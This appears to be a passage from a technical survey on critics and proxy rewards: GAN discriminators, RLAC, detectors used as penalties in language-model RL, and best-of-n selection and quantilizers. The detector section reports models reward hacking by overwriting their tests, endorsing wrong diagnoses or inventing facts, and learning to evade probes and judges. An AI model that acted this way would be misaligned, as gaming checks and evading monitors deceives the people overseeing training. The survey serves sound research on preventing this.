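Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. They define distortion as the average difference between the restored picture and the original, by any measure. They define perceptual quality as the distance between the distribution of restored pictures and the distribution of natural ones. With one common distance, total variation, it determines how well an ideal observer could tell the two kinds apart:

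chance of a correct guess = ½ + ½ · distance

At a distance of zero, the observer can only toss a coin.

The smallest distance that any method can achieve while keeping distortion below a limit D can be plotted as a curve against D. Blau and Michaeli proved that this curve never rises as D grows and, for most common distances, is convex. A method on the sloping part of the curve can improve realism only by accepting more error. Convexity makes this tradeoff most severe at the ends, so a method that already has very low error must give up a lot of realism for a little more accuracy.

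Convexity also explains why a fixed penalty weight is enough here. In the driving example, smooth merging lay in a dent in the curve, so no weight could select it. This curve has no dents, so engineers can in principle reach any compromise on it by choosing λ in the loss "distortion + λ · discriminator term".

For squared error, perfect realism at most doubles the smallest possible error. The proof is short:

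1. For a given small picture, let m be the average of all the originals that could have produced it, weighted by their probabilities. Choosing m gives the smallest expected squared error, D_min.
2. Instead of m, pick one of those possible originals at random, according to the same probabilities. Over many small pictures, these picks have exactly the distribution of natural pictures, so their realism is perfect.
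3. The pick and the true original are independent draws from one distribution with mean m. The expected squared distance of each from m is D_min, so the expected squared distance between them is 2 · D_min.

The striped shirt reaches this limit, since grey has an error of 0.25 and a random choice of black or white has an error of 0.5. In other cases, perfect realism requires less than double the error. SRGAN's PSNR was 2.4 to 2.7 decibels below that of the network trained on pixel error. This gap is within the theorem's 3-decibel limit for perfect realism, though SRGAN's realism was not perfect.

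The statement can be this exact because both goals have mathematical definitions. The original photograph is available during training, so a program can compute the error. Realism is a distance between two distributions, and engineers have samples from both. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) notes that older attempts to score picture quality without the original had limited success, and that generative models led to the idea of defining quality through distributions instead.

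Most intended objectives can't be defined as resemblance to real examples. Engineers could train a discriminator on recordings of human drivers, but it would measure resemblance to human driving and might penalize a better way of merging. Even with photographs, realism is only part of what people want. A photograph unrelated to the input is still realistic, and an enlarged number plate can look genuine while showing the wrong digits. Ledig and colleagues caution that methods which invent detail may be less suitable for medicine or surveillance.

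### Limited discriminators and circular training

Blau and Michaeli's theorem concerns the true distance between distributions, which a real discriminator only estimates. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a discriminator can do no better than guessing even when the generator's images are still far from the real distribution. The discriminator has a limited number of parameters, so a generator that produces only a limited number of different images can be enough to fool it. The number of images needed grows roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size.

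*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) found that, in practice, the variety of generated images grew nearly in proportion to the size of the discriminator, up to a plateau. With the two smallest discriminators, a batch of 400 images had at least an even chance of containing duplicates. By the birthday problem, 400 random draws from about 115,000 equally likely images would have an even chance of including a duplicate.

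Training may also fail to settle at all. Arora and colleagues compare the contest to rock, paper, scissors, where every fixed choice loses to some other choice. A very small example shows how circling can arise even when a stable solution exists. Suppose all the real data are at 0, the generator puts all its output at θ, and the critic scores a point x as ψx. The critic adjusts ψ to score the real data above the generated data, and the generator adjusts θ to raise its own score. With a step size of 0.1, both update at once:

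new θ = θ + 0.1ψ

new ψ = ψ − 0.1θ

The solution is θ = ψ = 0, but every step multiplies the distance from it by √1.01. The pair circles the solution in about 63 steps and ends up 37% further away than it started. This happens because the critic still has a slope when the generator reaches 0, which pushes the generator out on the other side.

Penalising the critic's slope stops this. If the second update becomes ψ − 0.1(θ + ψ), the distance shrinks by nearly 5% per step on average. Convergence also depends on which slope the penalty targets. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) proves that WGAN-GP, a popular method whose penalty pushes the slope towards 1 rather than 0, does not converge on a minimal problem of this kind.

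In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025), Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues combined slope penalties with a discriminator that scores each generated image relative to a real one. On a test with 1,000 kinds of image, their generator produced all 1,000, compared with 693 when they removed this pairing. With a penalty on real images only, training broke down with or without the pairing. Their convergence proof covers only training that starts close to the solution, which engineers cannot normally verify. The version with a penalty on real images only also meets the proof's conditions, even though its training broke down in the test.

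Similar problems occur with text. *TraceForge* (2026) describes training a generator to write reasoning traces like those of an existing family of models. A critic smaller than the generator learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps. It still scored well on held-out pairs, so the usual test did not reveal the problem, but the generator learned nothing from the critic. With a critic at least as large as the generator, progress stopped after five rounds, when a judge's authenticity score averaged 0.68 for generated traces and 0.66 for genuine ones. Using the critic to pick the best of four generated traces raised their average to 0.82. This is so far above the genuine traces' score that it suggests selection made the generated traces, as a group, less like the genuine ones.

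### RLAC: a critic whose claims are checked

A discriminator needs examples of what it is defending. Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic (RLAC) needs a way to check single faults instead. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, designed it for texts that must meet many requirements at once, such as a biography in which every claim should be true. Checking every claim is expensive, and nobody can run every possible test of a program. One round works as follows:

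1. The generator, a language model, writes several outputs for each prompt.
2. The critic, another language model, names one likely fault in each output. For a biography this is a false claim, and for a program it is an input on which the program should fail.
3. An external validator checks whether the fault is real.
4. The generator trains to prefer outputs in which the validator confirmed no fault.
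5. The critic proposes several faults per output and trains to prefer the ones that the validator confirmed.

In one biography, the untrained critic disputed that the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud was a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it instead disputed that she had led a Friday prayer in a mosque, on the grounds that the prayer took place in a church hall.

The main comparison used biographies of 120 people for training and 50 for testing. FactTune-FS checks every claim against Wikipedia, and ArmoRM is a fixed reward model. The table gives average results for eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B.

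| Training | Correct claims | False claims | Share correct | Checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC was slightly more accurate than FactTune-FS while using less than a fifth as many checks. The reduction in checks is the stronger result, since the gap in accuracy is small and RLAC's biographies also contained fewer correct claims. RLAC was also more accurate in three repeated runs with a smaller model, at 83.1% against 79.3%. The final test used the same fact-checking system as training, so it would not reveal outputs that exploit that system's mistakes.

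In programming, RLAC raised a model's average score on several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6. Training on the dataset's own tests raised it to 55.9, and training with a fixed reward model raised it to 55.3. RLAC ran 192,000 tests, while training on the dataset's tests ran 7.86 million. The validator was weaker here because it took the correct output for each new test from a solution written by the same model before training. That solution had been checked only against the dataset's own tests. When GPT-4o wrote the solutions instead, the average was almost the same, at 56.5.

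### What the external check adds

Without a validator, a critic can get its reward by objecting to everything, and the generator then learns to avoid whatever the critic flags. A reliable validator keeps false objections from penalizing the generator. To stop the critic from inventing claims, Wu and colleagues' biography validator first confirms that the disputed claim appears in the sentence. When they replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 60.7%, just below the 61.9% it had before training.

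The critic can still miss faults. Suppose a biography has 30 claims, of which 3 are false. A critic that picks a claim at random finds a fault 10% of the time, so the generator's average reward is the share of claims that are correct. A perfect critic finds a fault whenever there is one, so only biographies with no false claims earn a reward. Wu and colleagues assume a perfect critic when they argue that their game has the same solution as checking every requirement.

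When the critic was frozen in programming, the share of its proposed tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the retrained critic's share stayed above 39%. The generator benefited modestly from the retraining, scoring 93.3% on the HumanEval benchmark with the retrained critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of about two problems out of 164.

With biographies, the generator made a slightly higher share of correct claims under the frozen critic (82.5%) than under the retrained one (81.7%), but it did so by writing less. It made 17.8 correct claims per biography under the frozen critic, compared with 21.6 under the retrained critic and 19.6 before training. The check does not reward informative biographies, so an engineer who looked only at the share of correct claims would have chosen the frozen critic.

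RLAC uses the validator's verdict as the whole reward, but engineers with a fixed proxy could subtract a penalty from it for each confirmed fault. On the motorway, a critic could choose which trips a person should review. This might uncover rare blocked ramps that a random sample of trips would miss, but it would work only if the reviewer could recognise the harm from the recording.

### When critic and system share an error

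A critic and a policy trained together can also agree too early instead of circling endlessly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other without outside evidence can settle on the same shortcuts. The simplest case is a model that acts as its own critic. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewards a model when its answer agrees with its other answers to the same question, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets the full reward. At first this worked about as well as training on known correct answers, but later the model began to optimise consistency instead of correctness, with a risk of collapse.

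*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes safeguards, such as intervening when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

A generator and critic can collude even when both are scored against correct answers. *V₁* (2026) trains one model both to write programs and to judge them, with real tests as the standard for both. If the model learns to judge using pairs of wrong programs, it may start to write empty ones, which fail the tests but earn it a reward as a judge because they are very easy to judge. In RLAC, the critic and generator are separate models with opposed rewards, which removes this particular incentive.

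When no program or encyclopaedia can check the output, the outside check is often another language model. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) retrains a critic as the writing model changes, but uses a fixed model, gpt-oss-120B, to score the critic's advice throughout. Because this judge is fixed, it cannot drift into agreement with the writing model and the critic. However, it is itself a frozen critic, and both models are learning to produce what it scores highly.

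A better verifier helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak verifier, which agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of judgements, with a strong one that agreed on 92%. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200, while the model trained with the strong one was still improving at the end of training. But the panel still rejected some of the improvements that the strong verifier credited.

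Only an outside measurement can reveal what the verifier gets wrong, as with an error that every model in an ensemble shares. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) constructs cases with identical records of what the verifier accepted but different records of what was correct. In some of its experiments, acceptance rose while correctness fell.

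## Detectors of unwanted behaviour as penalties in language-model training

Developers often train language models to write code by running an automatic test on each program and rewarding the model if the program passes. If the test has a loophole, the model can earn the reward without solving the problem. When the test must stay fixed, developers can add a detector, a critic that flags one kind of unwanted behaviour, and subtract a penalty from the reward of each flagged response. In most studies, researchers build the detector before training and leave it unchanged, unlike the retrained critics in the previous section.

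*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares ways of building and using such detectors over 670 training runs.

### Three tasks with loopholes

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, on three tasks.

| Task | Reward | Loophole | How the model cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving programming problems | 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles | A submitted program can replace the function that tests it | It passes its own test without solving the problem |
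| Answering patients' questions | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer | An incorrect answer earns half a point if it agrees with the patient's own suggestion | It endorses wrong diagnoses |
| Writing short biographies | Points for detail, factual accuracy and quality | Detail counts double | It invents facts |

Nobody prompted the model to cheat or trained it on examples of cheating. The researchers ran every condition ten times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems.

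They had built the loopholes themselves, so they could close them and measure cheating directly. Their main baselines were the model before training, a model trained with the loophole closed, and a model trained with the loophole open and no detector. On the programming task, they counted a run as a failure if cheating responses outnumbered correct ones, or if the rate of correct answers fell below half its starting level. All ten runs without a detector failed.

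The first kind of detector was a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal activations. For the programming task, the researchers trained the probe on general examples of deceptive text, not on examples of this loophole. The second was a judge, a larger language model (usually Qwen3 235B) that scores each response from 0 to 10 for signs of cheating. The judge's instructions described how the test works but did not mention the loophole. The researchers set the flagging threshold to give false alarms on about 5% of honest responses in validation data. The usual penalty was 3 points, the same as the reward for a correct program.

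Neither detector worked well on the programming task, where most runs still ended in cheating. Models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, but far fewer than models trained with the loophole closed. Models trained with the probe solved slightly fewer problems than before training.

### Accuracy before training

Low accuracy alone cannot explain these failures. Before training, the judge classified 86% of a set of labelled responses correctly, and the probe 76%. Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated detectors with accuracies of 70% and 90% did at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy at both suppressing cheating and preserving programming performance.

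Accuracy was also a poor guide for choosing a judge. GLM 5.1, a more capable model than Qwen3 235B, was no more accurate on the labelled responses (85%), but models trained with it as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained with Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training and allowed less cheating, although the researchers want to test more judges before relying on this pattern. Letting a judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

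Training against a detector can teach a model to evade it, and no measurement made beforehand shows whether this will happen. In three runs with the Qwen judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in those runs, fell by between 30% and 34% on the same responses. A second judge is therefore not an independent check on the first, much as an ensemble of reward models cannot reveal an error that all its members share. The detector may also become less useful for later checks. After one run in which the model never cheated, the probe recognised only 48% of known cheating, down from 89%.

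### How large the penalty has to be

Wong and colleagues explain the success of the simulated 90% detector by comparing average rewards. Around the time cheating usually took hold, the model solved about 35% of problems honestly. A successful cheat receives 3.5 points from the test and the 3-point penalty 90% of the time, so its average reward is 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8. An honest attempt receives 0.5 for compiling and an average of 1.05 for correctness, and loses an average of 0.3 to false alarms, so its average reward is 1.25, which is higher than the reward for cheating.

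The same arithmetic works for any detector. Let h be the share of cheating that it flags, f the share of honest attempts that it flags, s the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, and w the penalty. Honest work earns more on average when:

w · (h − f) > 3 · (1 − s)

The right-hand side is the extra reward that cheating earns from the test. The table applies this condition to detectors from the programming task, using error rates measured before training and s = 0.35.

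| Detector | Accuracy | Cheating flagged (h) | Honest work flagged (f) | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 90% | 90% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Simulated | 70% | 70% | 30% | 4.9 |
| Probe, strict threshold | 67% | 13% | 0.8% | 16.0 |
| Probe, usual threshold | 76% | 51% | 10% | 4.7 |
| Probe, lenient threshold | 70% | 88% | 40% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 3.1 |
| GLM 5.1 judge | 85% | 67% | 4.2% | 3.1 |

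At half the usual penalty, w is 1.5 and the condition fails even for a perfect detector, because the right-hand side is 1.95. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that light penalties, and detectors that missed most of the cheating, did nothing to stop it. The table also supports their advice to choose a lenient threshold. The lenient probe is less accurate than the usual one, but it needs a smaller penalty because it catches much more cheating.

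The calculation gives the same required penalty for both judges, so it does not explain why one worked better. It treats h and f as constants, which they are only for the simulated detectors.

Averages over all problems also obscure what happens on difficult ones. On a problem that the model never solves, s is 0, and even the simulated 90% detector needs a penalty of 3.75 to remove the advantage of cheating. With the usual penalty of 3, cheating on such a problem earns a reward of 0.8, while honest work earns 0.2.

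Easier problems should therefore reduce cheating, and they did when Wong and colleagues compared three sets of programming problems, on which the untrained model's success rates were 20%, 38% and 49%. With no detector, all runs on the hardest set ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest. Cheating also took hold about 70 steps later on the easiest set, and performance after training was 4 percentage points higher. Training for twice as long on the easiest set made almost no difference, so the easier problems had not merely postponed the cheating.

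Very strong penalties caused a different failure. In some runs, the penalty was proportional to the detector's score, so it reduced the reward for nearly every response, including honest ones. At twice the usual weight, the average penalty was close to the reward for a correct program, so the total reward contained little information about correctness. In 40% of these runs, the model collapsed and returned only incorrect answers. Collapse was otherwise rare, with 12 cases in the whole study.

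Heavy penalties can work when the detector is very accurate on the unwanted behaviour. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with the reward R − λψ. R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, and ψ is a probe's score between 0 and 1. The table gives the results on new problems for one version of the probe.

| λ | Share of passing programs that cheated | Honest passing programs, as a share of all attempts |
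|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

At λ = 0.5, a cheat that the probe detects with full confidence still earns a reward of 0.5, more than an honest failure earns. The penalty of 10 was ten times the reward for passing, but honest success rose.

This probe had a large advantage over the general deception probe because it was trained on about 133,000 labelled attempts by the same model at the same kind of problem. Jiang and colleagues labelled the attempts using a stronger language model with access to the results of hidden tests. The experiment was also artificial, because the prompts openly permitted shortcuts. Under a neutral prompt, the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of attempts.

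Wong and colleagues also obtained better results with relevant examples. They trained a probe on responses from three runs that had ended in cheating, then repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, and cheating did not become dominant in any of them. The probe also suppressed cheating in seven new runs, but it became less reliable as training went on. The method requires someone to recognise the cheating first, and repeating each run would probably be too expensive in most large-scale training.

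### Random and exploitable errors

The simulated detectors made random errors, an advantage that no engineer can build into a real detector. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is actually good or bad, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the response, such as its format. A systematic error is exploitable if the model can produce the feature that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that feature.

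Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Most of these studies concern mistakes in the test rather than in an added detector. But the model earns a reward it should not get whether the detector misses a cheat or the test accepts a wrong answer.

Suppose a test wrongly accepts a share a of bad responses and wrongly rejects a share b of good ones, both at random. If r is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, the average reward is:

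a + (1 − a − b) · r

The first term is the same for every response, so it has no effect on a training method that compares responses. The factor 1 − a − b, known as Youden's J, scales the difference between good and bad responses. It corresponds to h − f in the penalty condition. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses J to model training with random errors. In this model, learning continues while J is above zero, stalls at zero and reverses below zero.

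Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, which lowers J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. However, Llama 3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, which the simple model does not predict.

Systematic errors can do much more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a program that checks answers to decimal arithmetic. Random errors and systematic rejections of correct answers delayed learning. When the program systematically accepted wrong answers, the model's accuracy stopped improving too early or collapsed, depending on what triggered the error. In the most extreme case that Gupta and Joshi report from these experiments, accuracy ended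 at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training with a correct checker.

The number of errors a checker made at first did not predict these outcomes. One checker accepted any answer within a certain distance above or below the right one. Another accepted wrong answers on one side only, so it made fewer errors at first, but training with it went worse. Its errors probably pushed the model towards guessing too high or too low, whereas the first checker's errors kept answers centred on the truth.

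Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct checker in one step out of ten mostly fixed the early plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it in every second step. This is encouraging for engineers who can sometimes measure the intended objective, although they would not know in advance how often to measure it.

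### Penalising flagged responses or dropping them

Engineers can drop a flagged response instead of penalising it, so that the model learns nothing from it. How the effects of dropping and penalising differ depends on how training uses rewards. Wong and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average for a group of responses to the same problem, and less likely if it is below.

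Suppose a group contains one correct program and one successful cheat, each with a reward of 3.5, and two wrong programs that compile, each with a reward of 0.5. The table gives each reward minus the group's average, before GRPO rescales the differences.

| What the detector does | Correct program | Cheat | Each wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Flags the cheat, with a penalty of 3 | +2.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
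| Flags the cheat and drops it | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| Flags the correct program by mistake, with a penalty of 3 | −0.75 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| Flags the correct program by mistake and drops it | 0 | +2 | −1 |

Penalizing the solutions that a detector flags makes cheating less likely, which dropping them from training does not. But a penalty does more harm when the detector flags a correct solution by mistake, because it trains the model to avoid that solution instead of only losing a training example.

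Dropping flagged responses from training can fail even when the labels are perfect. Wong and colleagues dropped every response that the true labels marked as cheating, but cheating still became dominant in four of ten runs. They defined cheating as replacing the test and passing it without a correct solution. Some responses replaced the test and also solved the problem, so they stayed in the training data and earned the full reward. The model therefore kept learning to replace the test, and dropping the successful cheats did not penalise it for doing so.

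With real detectors, dropping the responses that the probe flagged kept the probe's scores stable, but cheating still took over in some runs. Dropping responses flagged by judges had no benefit over penalizing them. Dropping responses also leaves fewer to learn from, so any cheat that the detector misses has more influence.

A filter helps only if it uses information that the test lacks. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model write example solutions to arithmetic puzzles and kept only those that passed the test. About 1.2% of the examples they kept had passed by cheating. Several models that had not learned to cheat under reinforcement learning alone did so after being trained on these examples, and the cheating rate peaked at 80% to 90% in two of them.

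Another option is to reduce the influence of a response suspected of cheating without penalising or dropping it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) proposes leaving the reward unchanged and shrinking the advantage, the score GRPO computes from how far a response's reward is above or below its group's average. The more strongly the response's internal activations resemble those of known shortcuts, the more its advantage shrinks.

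Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use flagged responses to train a part of the network that they later remove. Their method works as follows:

1. Add two small sets of parameters to the model, one to keep and one to discard.
2. When the detector does not flag a response, update both sets.
3. When it does flag a response, update only the set to discard, and make that update twice as strong.
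4. Between these updates, train the set to keep by itself on a separate task where cheating is impossible.
5. After training, delete the set to discard.

They tested it on Qwen3-8B with the arithmetic puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues, using a detector that recognised only one of three kinds of cheating. An ordinary penalty eliminated that kind, so the detector found no cheating, but the model cheated in another way on about 26% of puzzles. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. With the new method, the full model used the detectable kind of cheating on up to 38% of puzzles during training. Deleting the extra parameters reduced all cheating to nearly zero, and the model then solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

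The method never changes the reward, so a cheat gains no advantage from going undetected. Its main requirement is the separate task without a loophole, which engineers may not have when the intended objective is hard to measure.

### Improved detectors and their cost

Wong and colleagues used their findings from the programming task to redesign the detectors for the other two tasks. They lowered the thresholds, replaced the hardest problems with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and dropped responses flagged by the probe instead of penalising them. The table gives the change in cheating compared with training without a detector.

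| Task | Detector | Original design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical questions | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

On the medical questions, both improved detectors reduced cheating to the level of models trained with the loophole closed. That level was above zero because the untrained model already agreed with some wrong suggestions. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not change with the judge. The improved probe achieved these results even though, on labelled examples, it flagged 48% of acceptable responses along with 75% of the cheating.

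The biography probe failed because it detected only about 30% of the invented biographies that appeared during training, compared with 68% of those in labelled data. The improved judge stopped the cheating, but the biographies' average accuracy score was only 0.32, compared with 0.49 for models trained with the loophole closed. The score was 0.23 before training and 0.11 after training with no detector.

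The biography task also shows that success can be hard to measure. The researchers' performance measure adds the scores for detail, accuracy and quality with equal weight, and lowers the total for overly simple writing. By this measure, models that invented facts scored higher (1.46) than models trained with the improved judge (1.25).

Wong and colleagues conclude that "no intervention method fully mitigated reward hacking without impacting performance". An earlier conference abstract for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reported that better designs had cut cheating from 70–100% to 0%. The November version instead reports that some of the designs returned cheating to pre-training levels. It also describes detectors as no substitute for careful design of the training task, but redesign is not an option when the test cannot change.

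### Earlier evidence for penalties

The group's first benchmark, from December 2025, had also been more favourable to real detectors. It used an earlier version of the programming task, with three runs per condition and half as many training steps. A penalty based on the true labels eliminated cheating, and the resulting models solved more problems than models trained with the loophole closed. None of the three runs with a probe penalty ended in cheating, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. One of the three runs with a simulated 90% detector ended in cheating.

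The later study reversed that order. One likely reason is that the earlier probe was trained on examples of the same loophole, while the later one was trained on general deception. Three runs are also too few to be confident about rare failures. The two studies' results are more similar when comparing dropping flagged responses with penalising them. In the December results, cheating rose above 20% in four runs that dropped flagged responses and in one that used penalties, but dropping preserved about 2.3 percentage points more programming ability. An intermediate version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, added the medical task and reported that the best methods matched models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in cheating.

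Penalties may also prevent harm beyond the task. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that a large model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Penalising the cheating was effective at preventing this wider misbehaviour. Their detector was nearly perfect because it had access to the true labels, so the result does not establish that a probe or judge with the error rates in Wong and colleagues' study would give the same protection.

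## Adding the critic after training by filtering and re-ranking

A company that rents a language model usually can't add a penalty to its training, and neither can a researcher who studies someone else's social media feed. Both can place a critic between the system and its users to choose among the outputs or reject some of them. The system doesn't train against this critic, so it doesn't learn to evade it as the programming models in the previous section did. But picking the highest-scoring of many outputs is also a form of optimisation, and it can favour outputs that the critic mistakenly scores too high.

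### Choosing the best of n

Best-of-n selection draws n outputs from the system for the same request and delivers the one with the highest critic score. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves a limit on how far this moves the outputs from those of the original system:

KL(best of n ‖ original) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 the limit is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. It grows slowly, reaching 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

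The formula follows from the ranks of the outputs. Let u be the share of the system's outputs that score lower than a given one. If there are no ties, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for a single output. The best of n outputs has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so selection multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by n · u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Ties can only make the divergence smaller. For example, it is zero for every n if the system always produces the same output.

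Best-of-n selection also caps the probability of each output in a way that the KL divergence doesn't capture. The delivered output must be one of the n samples, so an output with probability p under the original system reaches the user with probability at most n · p. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for the Rényi divergences, the strictest of which tends to log n and is equivalent to this cap. Choosing the best of 16 keeps the probability of a one-in-a-million output below 0.002%, whereas under a KL limit of 1 nat it could reach about 10%.

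The main drawback is the extra computation, since the system has to generate n outputs for every one it delivers. A blockwise version, which selects among short continuations during generation, generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with a tenth as many samples.

Filtering also has a cap on how much it can increase the harm that the critic misses. If the critic passes a share *a* of outputs and the system tries again after each rejection, every passing output becomes 1/*a* times as likely. A filter that rejects 5% of outputs therefore makes any harm it misses at most about 5% more common.

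### Quantilizers

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a design called the quantilizer on a cap of this kind. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, illustrates the problem with the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution P over actions, such as the actions of competent people, and a score for each action. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of P's probability, and chooses at random from that part in proportion to P. No action then has a probability above P(x)/q. If c(x) is any cost that is never negative, it follows that:

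expected cost = Σ Q(x) · c(x) ≤ Σ (P(x)/q) · c(x) = (expected cost under P) / q

Here Q is the quantilizer's distribution. With q = 0.01, the expected cost can rise at most a hundredfold. The bound holds for costs that nobody has measured or thought of.

The next table applies both methods to the reference policy from the section on the KL penalty. Suppose the critic has the same flaw as mean speed and scores blocking highest, followed by crawling, smooth merging and ordinary driving.

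| Selection | Largest possible increase | Smooth merging | Crawling or blocking | Average intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% | 0.01% | 10.3 |
| Best of 16 | 16 times | 81% | 0.2% | 12.4 |
| Top 10% | 10 times | 99.9% | 0.1% | 13.0 |
| Best of 1,000 | 1,000 times | 90% | 10% | 9.0 |
| Top 0.1% | 1,000 times | 89% | 11% | 8.8 |
| Best of 10,000 | 10,000 times | 33% | 67% | −12.8 |
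| Top 0.01% | 10,000 times | 0% | 100% | −25.5 |

Mild selection works well even with this critic, because smooth merging is fairly common under the reference policy and the harmful policies are very rare. Choosing the best of 16 gives a KL divergence of about 1.4 nats here. In the earlier table, a policy trained with a KL penalty had a divergence of 2.0 nats and crawled or blocked on 24% of trips.

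In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind argue that limiting optimisation restricts an agent's abilities across the board, and they don't expect the gain in safety to justify that loss. The size of the loss depends on how rare the good behaviour is. If the reference policy merged smoothly on only one trip in 10,000, any selection strong enough to make smooth merging common would make crawling just as common.

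### When the bound is useful

The 1/q bound is useful if the trusted distribution's expected cost is known to be low enough that the system's owners can tolerate 1/q times as much. Suppose a support assistant's ordinary replies cost the company an average of 0.1 cents each in complaints. At q = 0.01, the average cost is at most 10 cents a reply, which may be acceptable. If an ordinary action has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing someone, the same bound allows a 1% chance, which is unacceptable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. It also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. An imitation of trusted people may give a small probability to things they would never do, and a quantilizer can multiply that probability by 1/q.

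The bound also weakens when a system makes many choices in a row. Three successive choices at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions a thousand times as likely, so if the harm comes from a combination of steps, the cap has to apply to whole plans.

Filtering can also remove benefits that the critic doesn't score. Suppose half of all drivers make way for ambulances and the critic doesn't score this. The top 1% of trips might all be ones where the driver didn't make way. Even if we count failing to make way as a harm, the hundredfold limit on how much filtering can increase it doesn't help, because it already happens half the time.

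Within its assumptions, though, the quantilizer is the best available rule. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that if no action may become more than t times as likely as under P, the average score is highest when the highest-scoring actions become exactly t times as likely, which is quantilizing with q = 1/t. Varying t gives every efficient compromise between the score and the guarantee.

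### Re-ranking X without its help

Social media feeds are well suited to adding a critic after training, because the platform delivers a list of posts that can be reordered without access to its model. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to doing this with browser extensions, which can also insert posts or rewrite their text. In the experiment on X described at the start, Piccardi and colleagues used such an extension to move hostile political posts down the feed. The study appeared in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and a post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. Re-ranking delayed the feed's initial loading by about three seconds.

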